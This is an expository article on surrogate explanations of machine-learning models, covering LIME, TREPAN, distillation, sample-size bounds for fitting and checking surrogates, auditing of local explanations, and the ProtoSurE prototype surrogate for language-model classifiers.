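# Learning interpretable surrogate explanations of a model from few examples and without ground-truth labels

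## Surrogate explanations, and what counts as an example or a label

A surrogate explanation is a simple model that people read in place of a complicated one. The complicated model, called the target, might be a large neural network or several hundred decision trees voting together, and nobody can follow how it gets from an input to an output. The surrogate is small enough to follow. It may be a short decision tree, a linear model with a handful of weights, or a set of prototypes, which are stored reference points that the model compares with each new input and that readers see as typical examples. An analyst trains the surrogate to reproduce the target's outputs and then studies the surrogate. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024) contrasts surrogates, which represent another model, with the toy models of science, which represent phenomena in the world. A good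 surrogate of a flawed medical model therefore reproduces that model's errors.

Training a model usually takes a lot of data, but some recent work reports that surrogates need very little. *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) reports that ProtoSurE, a prototype surrogate for language models, needs as few as 128 examples and no ground-truth labels. A ground-truth label is the true answer for an input, supplied by people or events rather than by the target model. The significance of such a claim depends on what counts as an example or a label, and on what the surrogate should get right. A surrogate could give the same outputs as the target for different reasons, and it could look quite different if the analyst had drawn other examples.

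### How to make one

The analyst collects some inputs and sends each one to the target as a query. The target's outputs serve as pseudo-labels, replacing the true answers in a training set. The analyst then fits a readable model to these pairs and reads it. *Surrogate Models*, which the Society of Actuaries published for insurers, gives much the same procedure for car-insurance pricing, using a new dataset for the queries. As Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) note in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the procedure needs only the target's inputs and outputs, not access to its internals.

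Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, works through a lending case. His target is a gradient boosting machine, a model that adds up many decision trees, and it predicts which credit card customers will default on next month's payment. Hall ran the target on the 30% of customers he had kept out of its training and fitted a tree three levels deep to the predicted probabilities. Two of the tree's branches lead to its extreme predictions:

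| Conditions on the branch | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Latest repayment status below 0.5 (no delay), and second most recent payment at least NT$4,747.50 | Lowest in the tree |
| Latest repayment status 1.5 or more (at least two months late), fifth most recent status at least one month late, and fourth most recent bill under NT$17,399.50 | Highest in the tree |

A loan officer can understand that within a minute. The tree accounts for about 86% of the variance in the target's predictions (R², averaged over three random splits of the data). That is a good fit for such a small tree, but it doesn't show whether the odd condition about a small bill comes from the target or from the tree. Hall warns that such a tree comes with few theoretical guarantees that it represents the model accurately, and he tells practitioners always to report an error measure with it.

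Hall's tree is a global surrogate, meaning it imitates the target on all inputs of interest. A local surrogate imitates the target only near one input, such as one refused applicant, where even a crude model may match it closely. The difficulty is defining "near". Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, compared how several methods build the neighbourhood. One samples points around the input. Another finds the closest input that gets the opposite output and samples points around that. Two popular methods gave conflicting explanations of the same random forest prediction, and a practitioner had no way to choose between them. Poyiadzi and colleagues attribute the conflict to unstated aims. For example, a refused customer wants to know how accepted customers differed, while a regulator examining the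 same model looks for signs of discrimination.

### From TREPAN to LIME

The idea goes back to the 1990s, when researchers wanted to extract readable rules from trained neural networks. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, treated this as an ordinary learning problem, except that the network could label any input they made up. Ordinary tree learners run short of data towards the bottom of the tree, because each split divides what is left. To address this, their algorithm, TREPAN, generates new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and queries the network on them. It always extends the tree where the expected gain in agreement with the network is largest. Craven's 1996 thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, presented TREPAN as a method for any learned model and tested it on networks that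 forecast exchange rates and controlled elevators.

Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) developed model compression to turn large ensembles into models small enough to run on a hearing aid, not to make them readable. The method passes unlabelled data through the large model and trains a small one on the resulting scores. Ba and Caruana, in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, later used it to train shallow speech-recognition networks, and observed that a perfect mimic would also copy the large model's mistakes. Even with 1.1 million training points, their best mimic had an error rate of 20.0%, against 18.5% for the ensemble it imitated. They attributed the gap to a shortage of unlabelled data.

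Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the practice of training one model on another's outputs its current name, distillation. They also explained why it can need less data than ordinary training. A true label names only one class, while the large model's output gives a probability for every class. Even the tiny probabilities carry information, such as that a picture of a BMW is much more likely to be mistaken for a garbage truck than for a carrot. In one experiment they removed every handwritten 3 from the small network's training data, and after they adjusted a single constant, the network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. They also found that mixing in some true labels helps, because when a small model cannot match the large one, it does better to err towards the correct answer. This is useful when the goal is performance,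 but if the small model is meant to explain the large one, such an error still misrepresents the large model.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, brought surrogates back to explanation with LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. For a text, LIME works as follows:

1. It represents the text as a list of the words present.
2. It deletes random subsets of those words, thousands of times over, and queries the target on each damaged copy z. The target's output f(z) serves as the label.
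3. It gives each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. It selects at most K words and fits a linear model g to them, choosing the coefficients that make the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible.

The K coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's list for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues call such explanations "locally faithful", although LIME minimises a difference between outputs.

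### Four ways to be right

Fidelity is the share of a stated set of inputs on which the surrogate's output equals the target's. Accuracy is the share on which a model's output equals the true answer. Craven and Shavlik measured both on test data for four tasks:

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Tree fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA sites where the copying of a gene starts) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
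| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

In the promoter row, the tree matched the true labels more often than it matched the network. The tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of the sequences, and because there are only two classes, exactly one of them was right each time. Their accuracies differ by 3.0 points, so the network alone was right on about 8.7% of the sequences and the tree alone on about 5.7%. The tree is therefore nearly as accurate as the network, but it gets the network's output wrong on about one sequence in seven.

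Accuracy and fidelity constrain each other when they are measured on the same inputs. Suppose a target has 90% accuracy on 100 inputs and a surrogate has 95% fidelity, so the two disagree on five inputs. The surrogate's accuracy is lowest, at 85%, if the target is right on all five, and highest, at 95%, if the surrogate is right on all five. In general, a surrogate's accuracy lies within (100 − fidelity) percentage points of the target's. Fidelity alone puts no bound on accuracy, since the target may be wrong on every input. Papers do not always distinguish the two terms. Wei and colleagues, for example, list agreement with the language model under "Accuracy", but this is fidelity because it does not involve true answers.

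An explanation is faithful to the extent that it identifies what the target model's output depends on. Suppose a lender's model refuses people based only on their postcode, and the refused postcodes in the analyst's sample are mostly low-income. A tree that splits on income might match 95 outputs in 100, but it would be unfaithful because the model doesn't use income. A regulator who read the tree would not learn that the model uses postcodes, and would approve the model.

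Something close to this happened in one of Hall's demonstrations. He simulated data in which four features determined the outcome and eight were noise, trained a target model on it, and fitted local linear surrogates in the manner of LIME. Near one high-risk input, the surrogate predicted 0.86 where the target's output was 0.82, but the largest contribution in the surrogate came from a noise feature. According to a separate calculation directly on the target's trees, that feature contributed little. The surrogate's R² over the whole neighbourhood was only 0.40, a sign of poor fit that the close match at the input did not reveal.

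A surrogate explanation is stable if refitting the surrogate on a fresh sample gives the same explanation. One hundred of the lender's applicants might produce a tree that splits on income, and the next hundred might produce one that splits on postcode, both with 95% fidelity. Or every sample might produce the income tree, which would be stable but still wrong. The R² of Hall's credit card tree barely changed across his three splits of the data (a standard deviation of 0.0011), but this is weak evidence of stability, because trees that split on different features can have similar scores.

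If income and postcode go together in every available record, more such records cannot favour a tree that splits on income over one that splits on postcode. The explanation is then not identifiable, meaning that the available observations do not single out one explanation. Querying the model about a well-paid applicant from a refused postcode would show which tree matches the model, even if the analyst had to invent the applicant.

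### Three things that "label-free" can mean

Most often the missing labels are true answers for the task, such as whether a borrower repaid. Fitting a surrogate requires none of these, but the target model was usually trained on many of them. Ba and Caruana discarded the labels on their 1.1 million speech points, but they had already used those labels to train the ensemble. "Label-free" in this sense describes only the fitting of the surrogate. An analyst with no true answers can measure fidelity but not accuracy.

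A method that needs no ground-truth labels may still need people to annotate concepts. For example, an annotator marks that a sentence in a hotel review is about cleanliness, or that an X-ray shows an enlarged heart, and the surrogate uses those concepts. Annotating concepts can take more work than providing ground-truth labels, because one input may contain a dozen concepts but have only one label.

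Reference explanations are records of what the target's output really depends on, against which a researcher could check faithfulness. They hardly ever exist. Molnar and colleagues point out that anyone can compute a model's prediction error against ground-truth labels, but nobody knows what the ground-truth explanation looks like. Hess and Ditzler (2023), in *ProtoShotXAI*, attribute the field's reliance on qualitative assessment to the same problem. Nearly every method has to work without reference explanations, so doing so is no particular credit to a method, and the lack of them makes its faithfulness harder to check.

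### What "few examples" may count

Papers usually report the number of training inputs, the real cases on which the analyst fitted the surrogate. The number of queries can be far larger. Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease data covered 303 patients, but TREPAN considered at least 1,000 instances before choosing each split, and most of those were pseudo-samples, artificial inputs generated to query the target. The average heart-disease tree had about twelve splits, so the total was roughly ten thousand queries. TREPAN also drew each feature separately from its own distribution, so some of the artificial patients may have had combinations of age, blood pressure and symptoms that no real patient would have.

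LIME is the extreme case because it explains one input and, in that sense, needs a single example. When Ribeiro and colleagues timed it on a random forest of 1,000 trees, each explanation used 5,000 pseudo-samples and took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, an image-recognition network, took around ten minutes. Either "one example" or "5,000 examples" would accurately describe the forest run, but only the larger number indicates how much computation it took.

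Measuring fidelity also requires inputs, each of which takes one query to the target. These inputs have to be new, because a surrogate tends to match the target best on the inputs it was fitted to. An analyst who trains a surrogate on 100 inputs and tests it on 2,000 has made 2,100 queries. If the analyst also chose the tree depth or the number of prototypes by comparing fidelity on further inputs, those count too.

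Many surrogates for text, including ProtoSurE, start from a pretrained encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Its developers trained it on a very large body of text, which counts of examples usually leave out. An analyst who downloads the encoder for free may reasonably leave it out too. However, a surrogate can learn a lot from a hundred examples partly because of that earlier training, so it may learn less from the same number of examples in legal Estonian or hospital shorthand, where the encoder has had less text to learn from.

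### Where labels are scarce and queries cost money

Explanations are most in demand where data are hardest to get. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, cite lending, where the law requires a bank to be able to explain why it refused someone credit; the courts, where an automated decision needs defensible reasons; and medicine, where a researcher who screens for cancer wants to know its causes as well as who is at risk. Guidance from Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO's *Annexe 3*, lists surrogate models among the supplementary ways of explaining an opaque system. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that such serious decisions call for a readable model in the first place.

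Ground-truth labels in lending and medicine are slow and expensive to obtain. A lender learns whether a loan was sound only as the borrower repays it or defaults, and never learns this for applicants it rejected. Confirming a diagnosis may require a biopsy. Pseudo-labels are attractive because they can be obtained by querying the target model, but this usually has drawbacks. Vendors charge for each request to a commercial model, and a hospital that queries an outside system about real patients has to send their records to another company's servers. A small clinic or credit union could use a method that needed a hundred queries, but perhaps not one that needed ten thousand.

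## Theory: how many examples it takes to copy a model and to check the copy

Whether a hundred examples are enough is partly a mathematical question. Learning theory relates a fitted model's error to the number of examples used to fit it, and it applies both to fitting a surrogate and to checking one. The number needed ranges from zero to infinitely many, depending on what the analyst can assume about the target and the surrogate.

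### When a surrogate can match the target exactly

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, defined the problem as PAC-distillation, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The source class is the collection of models that someone might want to explain, such as all neural networks of a certain design. The surrogate class is the collection of permitted surrogates, such as all decision trees three levels deep. An algorithm receives one source model f and n inputs, which come independently from an unknown distribution D, and it returns a surrogate g. The error of g is the probability that the two models disagree on a new input:

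error(g) = P(g(x) ≠ f(x)), with x drawn from D

This error is 1 minus the fidelity of g on D, and it does not depend on ground-truth labels. The algorithm succeeds if, for every source model and every distribution, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is the most disagreement the analyst will tolerate, and δ is the tolerated risk that an unlucky sample pushes the error above ε.

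Suppose that the surrogate class can match every source model as closely as anyone likes, which Boix-Adserà calls perfect distillation. He proved that ln(1/δ)/ε samples are then enough. With ε = δ = 0.05 that is 60 samples, and lowering ε to 0.01 raises it to 300. The number of features and the size of the models do not appear in the formula at all. The proof explains how this can be:

1. Arrange all possible inputs in a series of growing finite sets, each containing the one before.
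2. For each set, some surrogate agrees with f on every input in it. If none did, every surrogate would have an error of at least 1 divided by the size of the set when D is uniform on that set, and perfect distillation would be impossible.
3. Draw n inputs, find the first set that contains them all, and return the surrogate that agrees with f on that set.
4. This surrogate can be wrong only outside the set. If more than ε of the distribution lay outside, the chance of drawing n inputs without hitting that part would be at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than δ once n reaches ln(1/δ)/ε.

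The algorithm starts with a complete description of the target f, so the samples only provide information about where inputs tend to fall. If the number of possible inputs is finite, the algorithm needs no samples, because one surrogate matches f on every input.

The theorem assumes that the algorithm has the whole source model, so it does not apply to an analyst who has seen only 60 outputs of a commercial model. It also requires a fixed surrogate class that contains arbitrarily good matches, so it does not cover an analyst who allows larger trees to get higher fidelity. Nor does it account for computing time. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, and finding the matching surrogate with "zero samples" could require evaluating the model on every one of them.

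### When no surrogate matches

A surrogate small enough to read usually can't match a large model exactly. The realistic goal, called agnostic distillation, is to find a surrogate g whose error exceeds the smallest error in the class by at most ε. A surrogate that meets this goal can still have low fidelity. If the best three-level tree has 70% fidelity, even an ideal algorithm returns a tree with about 70% fidelity, however many examples it gets.

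Copying a model can also take far more data. Boix-Adserà constructed a case with 2m possible inputs in which every algorithm needs at least m/(20,000ε²) samples, for any ε up to 0.01. The target always outputs 0. The inputs come in m pairs, and each available surrogate wrongly outputs 1 on one member of every pair. The best surrogate is wrong on the rarer member of each pair, so for most pairs the algorithm has to work out which member is rarer. This is like working out which side a slightly biased coin favors, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. At ε = 0.01 the bound is m/2, or 262,144 samples for 20 yes-or-no features. Boix-Adserà also cites a 2011 proof by Shalev Ben-David and Shai Ben-David that for some classes no finite number of samples is enough.

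These classes were constructed to be difficult. Boix-Adserà also gives an upper bound on the number of examples needed in the agnostic case. It is of the order of (V + ln(1/δ))/ε², where V is at most the VC dimension of the surrogate class (the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way). Small trees have a small VC dimension, so keeping a surrogate small reduces the number of examples needed to get close to the best fidelity it can reach, but it also lowers that best fidelity.

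The two cases also differ in how many more examples greater precision requires. Halving ε doubles the number needed when it grows as 1/ε and quadruples it when it grows as 1/ε². *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) analyses an intermediate case, in which an ensemble is distilled into a single model and the student class contains a close but not exact match for the ensemble. The number of unlabelled inputs needed still grows only as 1/ε. A surrogate class that almost fits may therefore need nearly as few examples as one that fits.

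Learning a small surrogate of a language model belongs to the agnostic case. Boix-Adserà considers decision trees and very small circuits "almost certainly insufficient" for distilling a large language model, because the model has memorised much more than they can hold. The problem is less severe for a narrow task, since a surrogate that only has to reproduce how the model sorts hotel reviews into positive and negative doesn't need the model's knowledge of history. But even for hotel reviews, there is no guarantee that any small surrogate matches the model exactly, and the figure of 60 does not apply without that guarantee.

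### Looking inside the network

Even where a matching tree exists, finding it can take too long. Finding the smallest tree that fits a set of examples is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case, and the problem remains hard even with free use of queries. Boix-Adserà got around this by using the network's internals. For each input x, a network computes a long list of activations, φ(x). He assumes that these activations encode every intermediate step of the tree, which is called the linear representation property. Specifically, for each path that starts at the root, there is a weight vector w, with norm at most τ, such that w · φ(x) equals 1 if x meets all the conditions on the path and 0 if it does not.

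His algorithm first searches for such paths. It starts from the empty path, adds one condition at a time, and fits a linear model to the activations to test whether they encode the longer path. It drops paths that fail. The search stays manageable because a network can encode only a limited number of paths with short weight lists. The algorithm then assembles the surviving paths into the tree that agrees best with the network. For a tree of depth r on d features, the running time is polynomial in d and 2ʳ, and the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of d.

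Boix-Adserà tested this on random trees over 100 yes-or-no features. He trained a network to imitate each tree, on 100,000 examples (1,000,000 for the deepest trees), and then tried to recover the tree from the network:

| Depth of the tree | Paths kept at each step | Fidelity of the five recovered trees | Average number of linear tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 100% for all five | 18,341 |
| 4 | 10 | 74% to 88% | 6,023 |
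| 4 | 200 | 100% for all five | 93,519 |
| 5 | 10 | 69% to 81% | 7,930 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 100% for four, 97% for one | 539,362 |

Half a million tests is only about 0.02% of the number an exhaustive search at depth 5 would require. But each test used 1,000 inputs for fitting, and the selection used another 10,000, so the method is unsuitable when only a hundred examples are available. The networks had also already learned trees. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can find a tree when a network contains one, but not whether networks trained on medical records or loan files do.

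*Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) extends the result to graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph. Flattening such a computation into one ordinary tree can make the tree enormous, so Le and Weber instead recover the small rule that the network applies at every node. The number of samples stays polynomial, but the running time is manageable only if the number of nodes is fixed, there are few rounds of message passing, and the rule is a shallow tree. Le and Weber do not present the theorem as a practical method for graphs of arbitrary size.

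An analyst without access to a target model's internals can sometimes learn it efficiently by constructing inputs that differ in well-chosen features. Suppose the target depends on only k of its d features. Boix-Adserà cites an earlier result that an algorithm can identify those features, and tabulate the target's output for every combination of them, with no sample of real inputs and a number of queries that grows as k log d + 2ᵏ log(1/δ). Learning the same function from noisy random examples, where the analyst can't choose the inputs, is widely believed to take on the order of dᵏ operations.

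### Counting trees

Often an analyst has only a sample of inputs and the target's output on each, and must use that sample to determine which surrogate fits. The sample size needed depends on the number of candidate surrogates.

A complete tree the size of Hall's credit card tree, three levels deep, tests one feature at each of 7 points and has 8 leaves, each with one of two outputs. With 20 yes-or-no features to choose from, there are at most 20⁷ × 2⁸ such trees, or about 328 billion.

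Suppose first that one of them matches the target exactly, and that the analyst picks any tree that agrees with all n outputs in the sample. A tree that disagrees with the target on more than 5% of inputs has at most a 0.95ⁿ chance of getting through n random examples without a mismatch. The chance that any such tree gets through is at most 328 billion times that. Keeping this below δ requires

n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε = (26.5 + 3.0)/0.05 ≈ 590,

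where N is the number of trees and ε = δ = 0.05.

If no tree matches exactly, agreement with the whole sample is no longer a usable test. The analyst has to estimate every tree's disagreement and choose the lowest. The standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality applied to all the trees at once, gives

n ≥ (ln N + ln(2/δ))/(2ε²) = (26.5 + 3.7)/0.005 ≈ 6,000.

With that many examples, every tree's measured disagreement is within 5 points of its true value, with 95% confidence. The tree with the lowest measured disagreement is then at most 10 points worse than the best tree. Reducing that gap to 5 points takes about 24,000 examples.

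The same formulas give these figures for other trees, again with ε = δ = 0.05:

| Permitted trees | Examples if one matches exactly | Examples to measure every tree within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| One question, 20 features | 150 | 1,600 |
| Depth 3, 20 features | 590 | 6,000 |
| Depth 3, 100 features | 820 | 8,300 |
| Depth 5, 20 features | 2,400 | 24,000 |

The number of examples required grows much faster with tree depth than with the number of features. Five times as many features add less than 40% to it, while two more levels of depth quadruple it. With 128 examples and trees of depth 3 on 20 features, the guarantees are weak. A tree that agrees with all 128 examples could still disagree with the target on 23% of new inputs, and if no tree matches exactly, the measured fidelities are accurate only to within 34 percentage points.

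A sample of 128 examples may still be enough, because the bounds are for the worst-case target and distribution, and real cases are usually easier. An experimenter may well fit a surrogate to 128 examples and find that it has 90% fidelity. The evidence for that fidelity would come from the test on new inputs, with very little from the theory. Getting the same tree from repeated fits is harder than getting good fidelity and can take many more examples.

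### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

A small surrogate can fit better if it only has to imitate the target over a smaller region, as a local surrogate does. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes surrogates by their complexity, fidelity and coverage, which is the size of that region. When the region is tiny, the reader learns little from the explanation about anything outside it.

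Poyiadzi and colleagues demonstrated this on a neural network that separated two interlocking half-moons of points. They drew circles of different sizes around one input, sampled 2,000 points inside each, queried the network and fitted a linear classifier. Fidelity rose as the circle shrank, and the first feature's coefficient changed from positive in the largest circle to negative in the smaller ones. Whether that feature appears to raise or lower the score therefore depends on the radius. More samples would not remove this dependence, because each classifier describes a different region.

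*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) describes the benefit of a smaller region as a shorter explanation. The complexity needed to keep a global explanation's error below a threshold can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. For a local explanation in a fixed number of dimensions, the complexity grows only with the logarithm of L/δ, where L limits how fast the target's output can change and δ here is the permitted error.

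Using a smaller region does not always make a linear surrogate accurate. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) examines LIME's explanation of a photograph that a neural network classified as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. LIME divided the picture into 11 segments and gave the two most important ones weights of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first of these visible, the network still gave 77%. Uncovering the second raised this to only 81%, although its weight suggests a much larger effect. The two segments carry overlapping information, which a linear model cannot represent. An analyst could eliminate sampling error by querying all 2,048 combinations of covered and uncovered segments, but the linear surrogate would still be wrong. Sokol and Flach instead use shallow regression trees, which under certain conditions can match the network perfectly on all such combinations.

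Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, prove an upper bound on the number of queries needed to learn a sparse linear surrogate. The surrogate explains one input x using at most k of its d yes-or-no features, and must reproduce the target's output at x. They generate artificial inputs by flipping each feature of x independently, with a probability that falls as a locality parameter σ rises. The bound is polynomial in k, 1/ε and log d, provided that a solver finds the best surrogate for the sample, which is feasible for problems of moderate size. A faster method needs more queries as the neighbourhood tightens.

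Koriche and colleagues also connect fidelity to a quantity that is closer to a reason. Suppose a bank approves an applicant and the explanation names her income and her debt ratio. The relevance error is the probability that the bank's model would refuse someone who looks the same as her to the surrogate. Minimising this directly for a neural network is intractable, but Koriche and colleagues proved that

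relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ × fidelity error,

where the fidelity error is a scaled average of the squared difference between the surrogate's and the target's outputs. For k = 5, the multiplier is about 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3. The bound runs in one direction only, since an explanation can have a low relevance error and still fit badly elsewhere in the neighbourhood.

The multiplier is better at σ = 3, but coverage is worse. With 20 features, about 38% of the artificial inputs at that setting are exact copies of x. A low relevance error in such a small neighbourhood may only mean that almost nothing in it changed. Take the lender that refuses people based only on their postcode, treated here as one yes-or-no feature, and suppose an explanation of a refusal wrongly names income. Among artificial applicants with the same income, the postcode flips 27% of the time at σ = 1, so the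 relevance error is 27% and the mistake is obvious. At σ = 3 the postcode flips less than 5% of the time, so the same wrong explanation has a relevance error of under 5%.

### Why a perfect score on the training inputs proves nothing

For any target and any set of inputs, some decision tree agrees with the target on all of them, because a tree can keep splitting until every input has its own leaf. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) state this as a proposition in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*. Many different trees meet this condition, and Amgoud and colleagues call the selection of one "essentially an arbitrary choice".

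Their smallest example has two yes-or-no features and a target that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is present. The analyst has seen only two inputs, both without the first feature. The one without the second feature got output 0, and the one with it got output 1. A tree that looks only at the second feature fits both inputs and explains the 0 by the absence of that feature. But an input with only the first feature gets output 1, so the explanation is false for the target, even though the tree has 100% fidelity on the training inputs.

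Amgoud and colleagues also worked through a dataset of 101 zoo animals. Every animal in it that gives milk is a mammal, and every animal with feathers is a bird. These two rules contradict each other for a feathered animal that gives milk. A standard tree learner fits all 101 animals and splits on milk first, so its tree would classify such an animal as a mammal. We can't tell from the 101 animals whether the classifier under study would do the same.

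This is consistent with the counting argument, where agreement with the training sample implied something about new inputs because the analyst had fixed a limited set of trees beforehand and had 590 examples for choosing among them. Without such a limit, a perfect score on the training inputs shows only that the tree was large enough to store them.

### Checking on fresh inputs

Testing a finished surrogate is much easier than fitting one, because there is only one candidate left. If its true disagreement rate is p, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n fresh inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 128, this chance falls to 5% at p = 2.3%. An analyst who finds no disagreement in 128 fresh inputs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the surrogate disagrees with the target on at most about 2.3% of inputs from the same distribution. At the same confidence, certifying a disagreement rate of at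 most 5% takes 59 fresh inputs with no disagreement, and certifying 1% takes 299. These are almost the same numbers as in Boix-Adserà's theorem, because both come from the same expression.

Real surrogates disagree with their targets on some inputs, which makes the fidelity estimate less precise. If 13 of the 128 outputs differ, the measured fidelity is 90%, and the 95% interval for the true fidelity runs from about 83% to 94%. Another surrogate that scored 93% on a separate sample of the same size would not be clearly better.

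The 2.3% limit holds only if the fresh inputs were not also used to choose the surrogate. If an analyst tries 20 surrogates on the same 128 inputs and reports one that had no disagreements, each of the 20 had a chance to match the model by luck. Allowing for this raises the limit to about 4.6%. Using the test inputs to choose the number of prototypes or the depth of a tree has the same effect.

A low overall disagreement rate can also hide a high one in a small group, and for a hospital or a lender, the rare cases are often the ones that need explaining. If a group makes up 5% of cases, a random sample of 128 contains about 6 of its members. If the surrogate matches the target on all 6, its disagreement rate within the group could still be as high as 39%. A surrogate that is wrong on one group member in ten would match on all 6 more than half the time. Certifying 5% disagreement within the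 group takes 59 of its members, which requires a random sample of nearly 1,200 cases. Sampling the group deliberately takes far fewer cases, but an analyst would only think to do this if they already suspected that the surrogate fails there.

### Checking someone else's explanations

All these tests assume that whoever checks the surrogate can query the target. A rejected job applicant, however, receives only a decision and an explanation, from a company that may prefer a flattering explanation to a true one. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) asks whether many people in this position, or an auditor acting for them, could detect false explanations by pooling their decisions and explanations.

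In this framework, each explanation consists of a region around the person's case and a simple classifier that should imitate the company's model within that region. The auditor gets n random cases with their decisions and explanations, and cannot query the model further. The natural check is to test whether one person's explanation matches the model's decisions for other people in the same region. The auditor wants to know what share of people have explanations that fail this check too often.

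To check an explanation, the auditor needs other cases from the same region. Let λ be the probability that a random case falls into the smallest region the company uses. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the auditor may need a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/λ. With fewer, there are models and explanations for which any auditor has at least a one-in-three chance of getting the answer badly wrong. They also gave an auditing procedure for which the number of cases needed grows at about the same rate, so an audit is feasible when the regions are large.

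In high dimensions the regions can be extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three thin concentric spheres, where the model gives one output on the middle sphere and the other output on the two around it. A linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere, applied within a ball around that point, is either wrong on at least a sixth of the cases in the ball or covers at most a 3^(1−d) share of all cases, where d is the number of dimensions. With 10 dimensions that share is about one case in 20,000. With 20 it is less than one in a billion, and no pool of applicants contains a billion cases.

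*Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) supports this negative result for explanations that claim a constant output within a region, such as "everyone with these three attributes is refused". Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg are more hopeful about such explanations for low-dimensional tables, because Anchors, the best-known method for producing them, searches for the largest possible regions.

An analyst with query access can partly avoid the problem by inventing inputs inside the region. By the arithmetic above, 59 queries with no disagreement would certify at most 5% disagreement there, however small the region is. But that bound applies to the invented inputs, and a region that contains one real case in a billion may consist almost entirely of inputs no one will ever submit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that outsiders who see only decisions and explanations cannot guarantee that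 the explanations are honest, and that auditors need more access to the model. They also consider passing an audit necessary but not sufficient for trust, since a company could give explanations that closely match its model's outputs and are still misleading.

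## A few-shot experiment on language models: ProtoSurE

Learning theory gives only weak guarantees for a surrogate fitted to 128 outputs of a language model, so the evidence has to come from experiments. ProtoSurE is a prototype surrogate that explains how a language model sorts texts into classes, such as positive and negative hotel reviews. *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) introduced it as a preprint in May 2025, and a revised version appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026.

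### How ProtoSurE works

A trained ProtoSurE surrogate classifies a text in six steps:

1. It splits the text into sentences at full stops, exclamation marks and question marks.
2. A pretrained encoder turns each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, which is a list of d numbers.
3. An attention layer mixes the token embeddings within each sentence, using the weights softmax(S + r̂). S contains ordinary attention scores computed from the embeddings, and r̂ contains an attribution score for each token, which estimates how much that token influenced the target's output. The attribution scores in a sentence sum to 1.
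4. A weighted average of the mixed embeddings gives one embedding h for the sentence. Tokens that received more attention get slightly more weight.
5. The surrogate compares h with each of K prototypes by cosine similarity, cos(h, p) = h · p / (|h||p|). This equals 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.
6. A linear classifier multiplies each similarity by a learned weight for each class. The surrogate adds up the results over all sentences and picks the class with the highest total.

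Wei and colleagues create the prototypes by encoding every sentence in the training texts and grouping the embeddings with K-means, an algorithm that finds K cluster centres and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. The centres become the initial prototypes, which training then adjusts. For each prototype, the reader sees the training sentence whose embedding is closest to it.

Training minimises a loss with three parts:

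loss = cross-entropy(ŷ, ỹ) + 0.1 × L_proto + 0.1 × L_diversity

L_proto = −(1/K) Σₖ maxᵢ cos(hᵢ, pₖ)

L_diversity = (1/(K(K − 1))) Σ |pⱼ · pₖ|, summed over all pairs with j ≠ k

The cross-entropy is large when the surrogate's prediction ỹ gives a low probability to the target's class ŷ. L_proto falls when every prototype has at least one training sentence close to it, so that there is a suitable sentence to show the reader. L_diversity falls when the prototypes differ from each other. Only the cross-entropy uses the target's output, and it uses only the class, so ProtoSurE does not use the extra information that Hinton and colleagues found in a large model's probabilities.

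Wei and colleagues illustrate the result with a three-sentence hotel review:

| Sentence is about | Closest prototype | Similarity | Weight for "positive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotless room, comfortable bed | Cleanliness | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Helpful staff | Service | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Good breakfast | Breakfast | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The contributions add up to 2.02 for "positive" and 0.45 for "negative", so the surrogate classifies the review as positive. The example includes only the closest prototype for each sentence, whereas in a real surrogate the others also contribute.

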